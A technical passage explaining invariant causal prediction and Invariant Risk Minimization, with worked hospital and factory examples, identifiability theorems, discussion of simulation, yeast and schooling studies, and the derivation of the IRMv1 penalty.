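The hospital example has two candidates and therefore four subsets. For Method I, the table gives the large-sample limit of the F statistic, which is 1 for an invariant set. For Method II, it gives each hospital's residual variance after a pooled fit with equal numbers of patients from each.

| Set | Slopes in environment 1 | Slopes in environment 2 | Method I, predicting environment 1 | Method I, predicting environment 2 | Method II, residual variances | Result |
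|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None (variance of Y is 5) | None (variance of Y is 2) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 5 and 2 | Fails |
| {X1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Passes |
| {X2} | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1.75 | 3.4 | 1.21 and 1.71 | Fails |
| {X1, X2} | 1/2, 1/2 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 0.59 and 0.84 | Fails |

Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns {X1}. The last row shows why Method I leaves out each environment in turn. The weights fitted in the second hospital predict slightly better than expected in the first, and the problem becomes obvious only when the weights are fitted in the first hospital and tested in the second.

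The two methods can need very different amounts of data. By a normal approximation, Method I needs about 50 patients per hospital for a 90% chance of rejecting {X1, X2}, while Method II needs nearly 500. Method II needs more because its pooled regression weights are a compromise between the two sets of weights, so the residual variances differ less.

Method II can miss a difference even with unlimited data. Suppose the second hospital supplies twice as many patients as the first. The pooled slope of Y on X2 is then exactly 1/2, which gives X2/2, the predictor with the same risk in both hospitals. Method II therefore accepts {X2}. It also accepts {X1}, and because the two sets share no variable, the output is empty. Method I still rejects {X2}, because it fits a separate slope in each hospital.

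### Why the output is unlikely to contain a false cause

Let S* be the set of direct causes. Since S* is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If S* is accepted, the output lies within S*, because the output is the intersection of all accepted sets. This happens with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof relies only on the test of S*, so ICP can test thousands of subsets at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing. A mistake about another set may shrink or enlarge the intersection, but the intersection stays inside S* as long as S* passes its test. An empty output always satisfies the guarantee.

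In the same discussion, Joris Mooij noted that most other methods for finding causes from conditional independences assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. For instance, a drug might raise blood pressure by one route and lower it equally by another, so that the drug and blood pressure look unrelated. ICP does not need this assumption, because a cancellation can only let more sets pass. Mooij thinks that faithfulness often fails in practice, but that the assumption ICP makes instead, that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes, is likely to fail too.

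For each set that passes, ICP computes a confidence region for the coefficients from the pooled data. Pooling is valid because an invariant set has the same coefficients in every environment. Variables outside the set get a coefficient of exactly zero. ICP then takes the union of these regions, which can exclude the true coefficients only if S* fails its test or the region for S* excludes them. Each of these has a probability of at most α, so the union contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. Setting α to 2.5% therefore gives at least 95% coverage.

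With 100 patients from each hospital and α = 5%, if the estimate for X1 were exactly 1, its interval would run from about 0.91 to 1.09. The coefficient of X2 would be zero, since the only set that passes leaves X2 out. If {X2} had also passed, the region for X1 would have included zero, and we could no longer have concluded from the data that X1 matters.

### Pooling environments and limiting the search

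Analysts can merge environments if some contain too little data to test. The guarantee still holds, because a mixture of environments that share Y's mechanism also has that mechanism. Larger samples give the tests more power, but merging may hide the differences between environments that would lead the tests to reject a wrong set of predictors.

An analyst can also try several groupings. With K groupings, each run at level α/K, the probability that all the outputs lie within S* is at least 1 − α, so the analyst may combine them. Bhattacharya and Linton recommend trying different cut-offs to check whether the answer depends on the split.

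The number of subsets is a harder problem. There are 2^p subsets of p variables, which is 8,192 for 13 variables and more than a billion for 30. Peters and colleagues suggest testing subsets in order of size, starting with the empty set. The search can stop as soon as the empty set passes, or as soon as the sets that have passed have no variable in common, because the output must then be empty. But confirming a non-empty answer requires testing every subset.

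Assuming that Y has at most a few direct causes shortens the search. With 100 variables, there are 166,751 subsets of three or fewer, which is a manageable number to test. But if Y has four causes, ICP never tests the true set and the guarantee no longer applies.

Another option is to select promising variables before running ICP. The lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, can do this on the pooled data. If the selection keeps all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, the final output lies within S* with probability at least 1 − 2α.

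This condition can fail when an effect of Y predicts Y so well that the lasso drops a cause. Suppose both hospitals had a nearly perfect test, with a noise variance of 0.01. The best predictor would then give X2 a weight of 0.99 and X1 a weight of only 0.01, so the lasso could easily drop X1. The slope of Y on X2 would be 0.998 in one hospital and 0.995 in the other, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred patients. {X2} would therefore pass, and ICP would report X2 as the cause. If the lasso had kept X1, {X1} would usually have passed too, and the output would have been empty.

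Later work offers faster algorithms that avoid going through every subset.

### Curved relationships

In the earlier example with the squared dose, Y = X1² + noise, {X1} fails the linear tests even though X1 is the true cause. Method II can handle this case by fitting a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to the pooled data. With enough data the curve approaches X1², the residual variance is 1 in both environments, and {X1} passes. Peters and colleagues also suggest fitting a separate curve in each environment and testing whether the curves are the same.

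Both suggestions assume that the noise is additive and has the same distribution at every dose. Suppose instead that the standard deviation of the noise equals the size of the dose. Y's equation is still the same in both environments. But the residual variance is the average squared dose, which is 4 in one environment and 1 in the other, so a comparison of residuals would reject the true cause.

A more general approach treats the environment as a variable E and tests whether Y is independent of E given the variables in S. This condition is equivalent to full invariance, so it allows any shape of relationship between Y and the variables in S, and any pattern of noise. Christina Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen used it in 2018 to develop nonlinear versions of ICP, which change only the test and keep the same search, intersection and guarantee.

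Such tests are difficult because they have to compare patients who are alike in every variable in S. If S contains ten yes/no variables, there are 1,024 combinations of values, and many will have few or no patients from one of the environments. If the dose is continuous, almost no two patients have exactly the same dose, so the test has to compare patients with similar doses. This works only if the distribution of Y changes smoothly with the dose. We cannot confirm this from the data, because a sufficiently jagged curve could pass through every point from both hospitals.

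A curve that is too smooth leaves systematic residuals at high doses. A hospital with more high-dose patients then looks different even though Y's mechanism is the same, so the test rejects the true set too often and the 1 − α guarantee fails. A test cautious enough to avoid this may accept so many sets that their intersection is empty. In the discussion, Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens said they expect tests that leave the noise distribution unspecified to have less power, perhaps much less in small and moderate samples.

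In the same discussion, Andrew Davison showed how to extend ICP to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression and regression for counts. His test compares the fit of one pooled model with that of separate models for each environment.

### Simulated data

Peters and colleagues first tested ICP on random linear systems with Gaussian noise and 5 to 40 variables. They drew 100 settings and generated 1,000 data sets from each. Every data set had 100 to 500 undisturbed observations and 100 to 500 observations with interventions. The interventions rescaled the noise of some variables and sometimes also changed coefficients. Peters and colleagues ran ICP using Method I at the 5% level, without specifying which variables the interventions had affected.

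At most 5% of ICP's outputs included a false cause. For every other method, that rate reached 40% or more. The other methods included ordinary regression, two algorithms that search for the best-fitting causal graph, and LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to work out the direction of causation.

The ranking changes if the aim is to recover the exact set of causes. LiNGAM was best in 54 of the 100 settings, ICP in 23, a graph search that knew the intervention targets in 14, and a graph search that ignored the interventions in 3. No theory justifies using LiNGAM on such data. An analyst who wants a best guess at the whole set might reasonably prefer it, but would have no bound on the error rate.

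The interventions could affect the target itself, which violates ICP's main assumption, so the low error rate suggests some robustness. But the way the graphs were generated implies that roughly 40% of randomly chosen targets have no direct causes, which makes the results less impressive. A method that always returned the empty set would be exactly right for those targets and would never name a false cause for any target.

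Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen ran a smaller simulation for the discussion. Of their ten variables, three were causes of the target and one was an effect of it. As they raised the correlation between neighbouring variables from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, ICP found fewer of the true causes. We should expect this because a variable that is highly correlated with a cause can replace it in a set, so more wrong sets pass the test.

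### Yeast genes

The yeast study was a harder test of ICP, using real data and experiments to check the answers. The data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Each strain had only one observation, so Peters and colleagues pooled the strains into a single environment and used the normal samples as the other.

To keep the check separate from the training data, they divided the strains into three groups. To test whether a gene affected others, they left out the group containing the strain that lacked that gene. They also removed any strain that lacked the target gene, because deleting a gene changes its own mechanism.

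For each target, they used boosting, another method for selecting predictors, to choose ten candidate genes. They then applied Method II to sets of at most three of these genes, which leaves 176 sets per target. They kept only results that identified a single cause, and discarded a target if no set had a p-value above 0.1, since that suggested the model was wrong.

Eight predictions were significant at the 1% level after a Bonferroni correction and could be checked against deletion experiments. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in normal yeast. Six of the eight were correct, while random guessing would succeed 9.2% of the time. Each rival method got at most two of its top eight predictions right. The preprint reports that the rivals did no better than guessing and the journal version reports that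 they did, but the table in both versions gives two out of eight as the 95% quantile for guessing, which favours the preprint's conclusion.

This is good evidence that ICP found some real causal effects, but eight predictions are very few. With six of eight correct, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 35% to 97%. The result also depended on choices in the analysis. Replacing boosting with the lasso gave five correct out of eight, and lowering the p-value required of the best set from 0.1 to 0.01 gave nine out of 21. When the number of predictions wasn't fixed, Method I made four, and three were correct.

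If all the assumptions had held, even one false cause among the eight would have been unlikely. Peters and colleagues list hidden variables, nonlinear effects and unintended effects of the deletions among the possible reasons for the two failures. The check may also have counted a correct prediction as a failure. But it was lenient in counting indirect effects as successes, since ICP is meant to find direct causes.

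### Schooling

The schooling study used survey data and had no experiments to check the answer. It covered 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, with 13 recorded attributes, such as test scores, family income and whether the parents had degrees. The target was whether a pupil earned a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two groups at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles, and then applied the logistic version of Method II.

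The empty set failed because pupils who lived near a college earned degrees at a different rate from other pupils. Of the 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. Based on these, a higher test score appeared to raise the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree appeared to lower it.

A variable's interval can exclude zero only if the variable is in every set that passed. All 1,565 passing sets therefore contained both variables. Only 2,048 possible sets contain both, so about three quarters of those passed, and the split by distance gave almost no information about the other eleven attributes.

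Bhattacharya and Linton questioned splitting the data by distance to college. Peters and colleagues assumed that distance has no direct effect on the target, but labour economists have long used it as a variable that affects whether people attend college. Parents who value education may also choose to live near a college, in ways that the recorded attributes do not capture. A large direct effect should have made every set of attributes fail, so the many sets that passed are some evidence against one. They do not rule out a small effect, or one that the other attributes partly absorb.

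Other discussants doubted that the answer was useful. Peng Ding and Avi Feller expected all 13 attributes to be causes and saw little gain in confirming two of them. Tyler VanderWeele found the effect of test scores hardly surprising. He challenged researchers to find an application in the social sciences where such methods teach us something new that isn't absurd. Both comments were more favourable to using these methods in genetics, where most variables do not affect each other and researchers can check the predictions with experiments.

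### A recent medical application

Changing the test can undo the guarantee even if the rest of the procedure stays the same. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) applied ICP to correlations inferred from a large language model's answers. They asked the model which of two invented patients a third one resembled more, and estimated the correlation between two clinical measurements that its choices implied. Their environments were three descriptions of patient populations for each of two diseases, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and multiple sclerosis. ICP returned a small set of candidate causes. Any such result describes a pattern in the model's answers, which may differ from the pattern in real patients.

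The test that Kabus and colleagues used compares only regression slopes, which it computes from correlations, as if every variable had variance 1 in every environment. In the hospital example, the correlation between X1 and Y is 0.89 in the first hospital and 0.71 in the second, because the dose varies less there. Given enough data, their test would reject X1, although its actual slope is 1 in both hospitals. The test can never reject the empty set, which has no slopes to compare. ICP can therefore name a cause only if the analyst leaves the empty set out. But if the target has no direct causes among the candidates, the empty set is the true set, and the proof of the 1 − α guarantee requires ICP to test it.

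## Reading the answer: complete, partial, empty or wrong

In the hospital example, ICP returned {X1}, the complete set of direct causes, but it often returns fewer. Peters and colleagues use the term "identifiable causal predictors" for the variables ICP would return with unlimited data. With only one hospital, there are none. Adding hospitals never shrinks the set, but whether it grows depends on what differs between them.

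### When ICP finds every cause

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP identifies all the direct causes if the environments include undisturbed data and a separate intervention on every variable other than Y. Each intervention can fix the variable at a value other than its usual mean, shift its noise, or multiply its noise by a factor whose square does not average 1.

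The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a set leaves out a direct cause and still passes. Its weights are the same in every environment but differ from the causal weights, so its prediction error consists of Y's noise plus leftover multiples of some variables. At least one of those variables affects none of the others. The environment that intervenes on that variable alone changes only that variable's term in the error. The distribution of the error therefore changes, so the set cannot pass.

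Two environments are enough if the second simultaneously changes the noise of all the variables other than Y. In this version of the theorem, the factors that multiply the noise must be random, independent of one another and continuously distributed, because fixed factors can offset each other. For example, if Y is the sum of two independent causes and some noise, and the variances of the causes change from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4, the distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set passes.

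Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, point out that intervening on every predictor is almost impossible in cell biology, where a problem can involve 20,000 variables. They describe this as the only case in which ICP guarantees full recovery of the direct causes, but Peters and colleagues also prove full recovery under much weaker conditions. Their result uses the "youngest parent", a direct cause that affects none of the other direct causes. If every other direct cause directly affects the youngest parent, a single intervention on the youngest parent is enough to identify all the direct causes, except for coincidental values of the coefficients.

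To see how this works, suppose X0 is the number of years a patient has worked at a factory. Long service raises the toxin dose X1 and also makes the illness worse directly:

X0 = noise of variance w

X1 = X0 + noise of variance u

Y = X0 + X1 + noise of variance 1

Both w and u are 1 in the first environment. The table compares two possible second environments, one that changes the dose's noise and one that changes the years of service.

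| Set | u changes from 1 to 4 | w changes from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Fails: variance of Y is 6, then 9 | Fails: variance of Y is 6, then 18 |
| {X0} | Fails: residual variance is 2, then 5 | Passes: slope 2, residual variance 2 |
| {X1} | Fails: slope is 1.5, then 1.2 | Fails: slope is 1.5, then 1.8 |
| {X0, X1} | Passes | Passes |
| ICP's output | {X0, X1} | {X0} |

Changing the dose, which is the youngest parent, reveals both causes. Changing the years of service gives only a partial answer, {X0}, which leaves open whether the dose has an effect. The size of X0's effect is also uncertain. Its coefficient is 2 for the set {X0}, which includes the effect through the dose, and 1 for {X0, X1}, which is the direct effect. ICP's confidence interval has to cover both values.

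Other interventions are less useful. According to Peters and colleagues, intervening on an effect of Y only rules that variable out as a cause, and we learn nothing from intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others.

### Interventions that leave no trace

Peters and colleagues give two counterexamples that show why their theorem needs its conditions. In the first, a variable's direct and indirect effects on Y cancel. Suppose experienced workers handle the toxin more carefully, so that X1 = −X0 + noise, while Y is still X0 + X1 + noise. Suppose also that X0 has the same distribution as the noise in X1. Substituting for X1 removes X0 from the equation for Y and leaves only the sum of the two noise terms.

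Suppose we add an environment that fixes X0 at 0 and another that fixes X1 at 0. The first makes no difference to Y. In the second, Y becomes X0 plus its own noise, but its distribution stays the same. The empty set therefore passes in all three environments, and ICP returns nothing, even though Y has two direct causes and each has its own intervention. The theorem excludes this case because 0 is the usual mean of both variables. Fixing X1 at 1 would raise the mean of Y by 1, so the empty set would fail.

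The second counterexample is the randomly rescaled cause described earlier, which changes the distribution of Y but not its variance. It also shows a mistake in the 2015 preprint, which states that the theorem still holds when ICP compares only coefficients and residual variances. A continuously distributed factor whose square averages 1 would meet the condition for simultaneous noise changes but leave the variance of Y unchanged, so the empty set would pass.

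The result about the youngest parent can set both examples aside because they depend on exact coincidences. Near-coincidences matter more in practice. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, notes that methods based on conditional independence often need the relevant associations to be bounded away from zero for finite-sample guarantees. Near-coincidences also make ICP less likely to find the true causes, though they don't affect its guarantee against false ones. If X1 were −0.9X0 + noise and all the noise had variance 1, fixing X0 at 1 would raise the mean of Y by only 0.1. An analyst would need about 4,200 observations per environment for a 90% chance of detecting this change.

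### An empty answer

Suppose the two hospitals treat the same mix of patients and differ only in their laboratories. The dose has variance v = 1 in both, and the test noise has variance s = 1 in the first and s = 4 in the second. There is no factory variable, and Y is again X1 plus noise of variance 1. The empty set passes because Y has variance 2 in both hospitals, and {X1} also passes. {X2} fails because its slope is 2/3 in one hospital and 1/3 in the other. {X1, X2} fails because the weight on X2 falls from 1/2 to 1/5. The two passing sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns the empty set.

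IRM and REx both select X1. For a predictor aX1 + bX2 with c = a + b, IRM requires c(1 − c)v + b − b²(1 + s) = 0 in each hospital. Only the term with s differs between these hospitals, so b must be 0. That leaves X1 alone and the zero predictor, and X1 has the lower risk. REx's condition also forces b to be 0, because the risks in the two hospitals differ by 3b². The best weight on X1 is then 1.

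ICP's silence looks like a defect next to two correct answers. But the data do not show that X1 is a cause. Here is another model, in which the illness comes first and makes the body retain more of the toxin:

Y = noise of variance 2

X1 = Y/2 + noise of variance 1/2

X2 = Y + noise of variance s

With Gaussian noise, this model produces exactly the same distribution of all three variables in both hospitals. Y has no causes in this model, but its mechanism is the same in both hospitals, as ICP requires.

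Ni calls a causal quantity identified if it has the same value in every model that satisfies the assumptions and produces the observed distribution. By that definition, data from these two hospitals do not identify whether X1 is a cause, however many patients are included. Ni's example is a chain of three Gaussian variables in a single environment. Three different causal graphs fit the same data, and in two of them the first variable has no effect on the last.

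So ICP's empty answer is an advantage if the question is whether reducing the dose would reduce the illness, but a drawback if the aim is only to predict. In both models, predicting from X1 alone has a risk of 1 in any new hospital that differs only in its laboratory, while always predicting zero has a risk of 2. An analyst who knows that patients received their dose before they fell ill could rule out the second model. Non-Gaussian noise could also help, but Peters and colleagues acknowledge that ICP does not use it.

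ICP can also return the empty set when that set itself fails the invariance test. Suppose years of service X0 affect the illness Y only through the dose X1, with X1 = X0 + noise and Y = X1 + noise. Both noise terms have variance 1, and the variance of X0 changes from 1 to 4 between environments. The variance of Y then rises from 3 to 6, so the empty set fails. {X0} passes, with a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 2 in both environments. {X1} also passes, with a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1, as does {X0, X1}. The intersection of the passing sets is empty, but each contains X0 or X1, so with probability at least 1 − α at least one of these variables is a direct cause of Y.

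Nguyen and Sabuncu use a case of this kind to argue that ICP is too conservative. They propose comparing the passing sets that contain no smaller passing set and choosing the one that predicts Y best. In the factory example, this rule chooses {X1}, which has an error variance of 1, over {X0}, which has an error variance of 2. They prove that the rule finds exactly the direct causes if all the tests give correct results and the environments affect every direct cause, either directly or through other variables. A single intervention upstream of all the direct causes can therefore be enough.

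*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) proposes a more cautious alternative. It calls a set minimally invariant if the set is invariant and none of its proper subsets are. The method returns the union of all minimally invariant sets, which is {X0, X1} in the factory example. In general, this union contains ICP's output and consists only of ancestors of Y, which are its direct and indirect causes.

Nguyen and Sabuncu's sharper answer depends on an extra assumption. Their proof attributes every invariance to the structure of the causal graph, which amounts to assuming faithfulness. Without that assumption, the factory data have another explanation, in which Y = X0 + noise of variance 2 and X1 = X0/2 + Y/2 + noise of variance 1/2. This model gives the same data whatever the distribution of X0, but in it the dose is an effect of the illness, so choosing {X1} would be wrong. The model's coefficients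 have to balance exactly, and many analysts would accept the risk that they do in order to get an answer. In the example where only the laboratories differ, Nguyen and Sabuncu's method also returns nothing, because it stops as soon as the empty set passes.

### When the causes are the smallest invariant set

{X0, X1} passed in the factory example even though X0 was not a direct cause. In general, once we know all the direct causes of Y, a variable that is not an effect of Y gives no further information about Y, so adding it leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. These larger sets do no harm to ICP's intersection, but a passing set can include variables that are not direct causes.

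Patel (2026) asks in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* when the direct causes are at least the smallest invariant set. The paper represents conditional distributions with kernels, functions that measure similarity. Its condition is equivalent to full invariance if the kernel is suitable, but with a linear kernel on Y it compares only conditional means, as IRM does.

The theorem assumes that no environment changes Y's mechanism, and that the distribution of Y given a set of variables differs between at least two environments if the set omits a direct cause of Y or includes a direct or indirect effect of Y. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects. The set of direct causes is the only minimal invariant set and the intersection of all the invariant sets, so ICP's answer is complete.

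This theorem is correct but adds little, because its last two assumptions already state that every other set fails. Patel acknowledges that these assumptions are not derived from weaker conditions on the causal graph, but does suggest a more concrete condition that would be sufficient for the one about missing causes. For each direct cause, some environment should shift that cause's distribution given the other direct causes, and the shift should not cancel out before it reaches Y.

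The factory example shows that this is not enough. The dose is the only direct cause, its variance rises from 2 to 5, and the change reaches Y. But {X0} is also invariant, even though it doesn't contain the dose, so there are two minimal sets. An environment that changed the dose's own noise would solve the problem, because it would change the residual variance for {X0}. The result therefore depends on which mechanism an environment changes, and a shift that comes from upstream may not be enough.

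Finite samples add a further requirement. Patel measures how much the conditional distributions for a set differ across environments, and proves that the method recovers the causes if this discrepancy is large enough for every non-invariant set. With five environments, "large enough" means more than about 209 times the squared error in estimating the distributions.

In simulations with eight variables and three direct causes, the test always accepted the true set, and it accepted at least 92% of the sets that added a variable that was not an effect of Y. But the procedure also has to reject every smaller set. There were only eight models, and it did so in three of them at a sample size of 500 and in seven at 2,000.

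A harder experiment had 1,000 variables and four direct causes. At a sample size of 2,000, choosing the smallest accepted set found the exact causes in three of eight runs, with an average of 0.62 false causes per run. Taking the intersection of the accepted sets found them in two runs and returned no false causes. The linear version of ICP from 2016 did better than either, even though the data were nonlinear. It found the exact causes in four runs and returned nothing in the other four.

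When no environment disturbed the direct causes, the intersection was almost always empty, as it should be. The simulated environments always disturbed the effects of Y, so the experiments could not show what happens when the assumption about those effects fails, although Patel says they do.

### When the true set fails the test

All of ICP's guarantees depend on the set of direct causes passing its test. In Patel's harder experiment, at a sample size of 1,000, the intersection rule returned an average of 0.38 false causes per run because the test sometimes rejected the true set. The paper also compared several test designs, each meant to reject a true set 5% of the time. Under a linear mechanism, one design rejected it 49% of the time and another 100%. The design the paper adopted rejected it 6% to 9% of the time, depending on the mechanism.

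Stronger interventions increase the difficulty. They make wrong sets easier to reject, but they also move the inputs to a range where the other environments have little data. A difference in the inputs can then appear in the test as a difference in Y's mechanism.

A perfect test would also reject the true set if Y's own mechanism changed. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variances of X1 and of the noise in Y both rise from 10 to 20 while the noise in X2 stays the same, so none of the four subsets of {X1, X2} is invariant.

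| Set | Slopes in environment 1 | Slopes in environment 2 | Residual variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | None | 20 and 40 |
| {X1} | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| {X2} | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| {X1, X2} | 1/11, 10/11 | 1/21, 20/21 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

When ICP rejects every set, as it would here with unlimited data, the empty answer is a warning that Y's mechanism changed or that the model is wrong in some other way. An empty answer does not have this meaning when some sets passed.

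With realistic sample sizes, the warning may never appear. By a normal approximation, about 120 observations per environment give Method II a 90% chance of rejecting {X1}, whose residual variance doubles. The slopes for {X2} differ by only 0.023, so even comparing them directly would need about 1,300 observations per environment to detect the difference reliably. ICP's own tests, which compare the sizes of the prediction errors, would need tens of thousands.

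With a few hundred observations, the true set and the empty set fail, while {X2} and {X1, X2} usually pass. Their intersection is {X2}, so ICP reports X2 as a cause of Y when it is an effect. REx also selects X2 here. The confidence interval for X2 would be narrow. The extra check from the yeast study, which discards a target if no set fits well, would not catch the error either, because {X2} fits very well.

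This happens because an effect that tracks Y closely hides changes in Y's noise. Those changes alter Y and X2 together, so the difference between the two barely changes. An analyst who doubts that Y's noise is stable has good reason to leave out any variable that is a precise measurement of Y.

### Hidden causes and errors that fall on ancestors

Peters and colleagues show that ICP remains valid when Y has hidden causes, provided those causes are independent of the recorded direct causes and no environment disturbs them. The hidden causes then form part of Y's noise.

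A hidden variable that affects both Y and a recorded cause is more serious. In the factory example, suppose a hidden genetic trait H raises both the dose and the illness:

X1 = X0 + H + noise

Y = X1 + H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1, and the variance of X0 again changes from 1 to 4. The dose X1 is the only recorded direct cause, but {X1} fails because the slope on X1 is 4/3 in one environment and 7/6 in the other. {X0} and {X0, X1} both pass, so ICP returns {X0}. This is wrong because X0, the years of service, affects the illness only through the dose.

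This error is mild, since shortening the years of service would still reduce the illness. Peters and colleagues argue that errors often take this form. Suppose a passing set contains some variables that are not ancestors of Y, and we remove one that affects no other variable in the set. They show that, under faithfulness, the remaining set still passes, because removing such a variable cannot create a new dependence between Y and the environment. Repeating this step leaves a passing set that contains only ancestors of Y. ICP's output lies inside every passing set, so it also contains only ancestors.

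The coefficients don't have this protection. Regressing on {X0} gives X0 a coefficient of 1, and regressing on {X0, X1} gives it −0.5. Its direct effect is 0 and its total effect is 1. An analyst could use this output to choose where to intervene, but not to predict how large the benefit would be.

If an environment intervenes directly on Y, the same argument implies that no set is invariant, so ICP with unlimited data returns nothing. But the argument requires at least one truly invariant set. Arjovsky and colleagues' example has none, so ICP can return an effect of Y when the sample is small. The argument also assumes that nothing in the system influences the environment. Splitting one hospital's patients by their test readings violates this assumption, and that split also made ICP return X2.

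In the yeast study, naming an ancestor instead of a direct cause would usually have counted as a success. So if the two failures were real errors, they were probably of the more serious kind, in which the named gene has no effect on the target.

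## Weakening to a shared optimal predictor: Invariant Risk Minimization

When the noise in Y changes between environments, ICP rejects even the true causes if it has enough data, although the best prediction from them stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that noise levels vary in real problems, and designed IRM to tolerate this.

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is also meant to work on photographs. ICP would have to search about 10²³⁶ subsets of pixels even for a 28 by 28 image, and according to the IRM paper, causal relations hold between the objects in the scene rather than between pixels. IRM therefore has to build its own variables from the pixels.

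"Invariant Risk Minimization" calls an intervention valid if the causal graph stays free of loops, the mean of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range. The variance must be limited because the paper judges a predictor by its highest risk over all valid environments, and unlimited noise would make that risk infinite for every predictor.

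Training data cover only a few of these environments, and minimizing the highest risk among those few does not find the causes. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training risks. In the hospital example, the result is 4/5 X1 + 1/5 X2. This is the best predictor for the second hospital alone, and it still uses the test reading.

### From two nested problems to one penalty

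IRM's ideal objective is one minimization inside another:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that for every e, w minimizes Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, Φ is the representation and w is the predictor built on it. Checking the constraint for each candidate Φ requires solving a separate minimization in every environment, which is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore simplified the problem in stages.

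Invariant Risk Minimization first replaces the constraint with a penalty, λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each environment. With a finite λ, a predictor can violate the constraint a little if this lowers its risk enough, so invariance becomes approximate.

To measure the violation, *Invariant Risk Minimization* restricts w to linear functions and the loss to squared error. The best w in each environment is then the least-squares solution, so an obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and that solution. Suppose the representation in the hospital example is (X1, kX2), where k scales the test reading, and w = (1, 0). The least-squares weights are (1/2, 1/(2k)) in the first hospital and (4/5, 1/(5k)) in the second, so the total penalty is 0.29(1 + 1/k²). The penalty should fall as k approaches 0, where the test reading disappears, but it grows without limit and then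 jumps to zero at k = 0. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore increase k.

The least-squares weights satisfy the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Arjovsky and colleagues instead penalize the squared difference between the two sides, which avoids inverting a matrix. In the same example, the penalty in each hospital is k², which is smooth and has its minimum at k = 0. The drawback of this stage is that w must be linear, a restriction that matters a great deal.

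The new penalty can still be reduced without changing the predictions. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 cuts the penalty to a ten-thousandth of its size. To prevent this, "Invariant Risk Minimization" fixes w in advance and trains only Φ. This doesn't limit the possible predictions, because a flexible Φ can include any transformation w would have applied.

The fixed w can even be the number 1. For linear predictors, "Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a weight vector v comes from some representation with a shared optimal w exactly when vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment. This means that, to first order, slightly scaling all the predictions up or down does not lower the risk in any environment. But this condition does not control how many dimensions the representation has, and representations with few dimensions need the most environments.

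The result is the practical objective, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ

Φ now outputs the prediction itself. Because the penalty uses a derivative of the risk, it also applies to other losses, such as cross-entropy. For the ERM predictor 5/7 X1 + 2/7 X2, the derivative is −12/49 in the first hospital and 12/49 in the second. Scaling the predictions up slightly would therefore reduce the risk in the first hospital, and scaling them down slightly would reduce it in the second. Pooling the data cancels the two derivatives, while IRMv1 squares them before adding them.

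No value of λ makes X1 alone the best solution here, because 0.860 X1 + 0.167 X2 also has zero penalty and has a lower training risk. Even when the causal solution is best, training may not find it, because the objective can have several minima, including one near the predictor that always outputs zero, and the result depends on where training starts.

Squaring a derivative estimated from a small batch of data overestimates the penalty on average, because noise makes the square positive even if the true derivative is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the derivatives from two independent batches, so that the noise averages out.

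### How many environments the linear theorem requires

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems in which Y = γ·Z1 + noise, where Z1 is a set of hidden variables and the noise has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The analyst sees only X, a d-dimensional linear mixture of Z1 and other variables Z2. Z2 may depend on Z1 and on the noise in Y. The rank r of a linear representation is the number of linearly independent quantities it computes from X.

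Suppose the same linear predictor on a representation of rank r is optimal in all the training environments. If there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they are in "linear general position", that predictor is also optimal in every other environment of this kind. Linear general position means that for any nonzero x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[X·noise], one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly, the environments have to differ in enough independent ways. Unlike ICP's theorem, this one does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular interventions.

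With ten inputs, a representation of rank 5 needs more than 7 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 19. The hospital example has d = 2 and r = 1, so it needs more than 3 environments. Two hospitals are too few for the guarantee, so the non-causal solutions found earlier don't contradict the theorem.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since one suitable third hospital was enough to remove the wrong solutions. Adding hospitals that differ only in v and s would never satisfy it. In all of them X2 − X1 is uncorrelated with X1, so for x = (−1, 1) the vectors all point in the same direction. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such failures have measure zero among possible covariance matrices, but environments that share most of their mechanisms do not produce arbitrary covariance matrices.

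*Invariant Risk Minimization* calls the theorem pessimistic because the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs, and reports that two environments often sufficed in experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) objects that IRM's objective is not tied to the rank of the representation, so the theorem does not establish whether minimizing that objective gives a representation of high enough rank.

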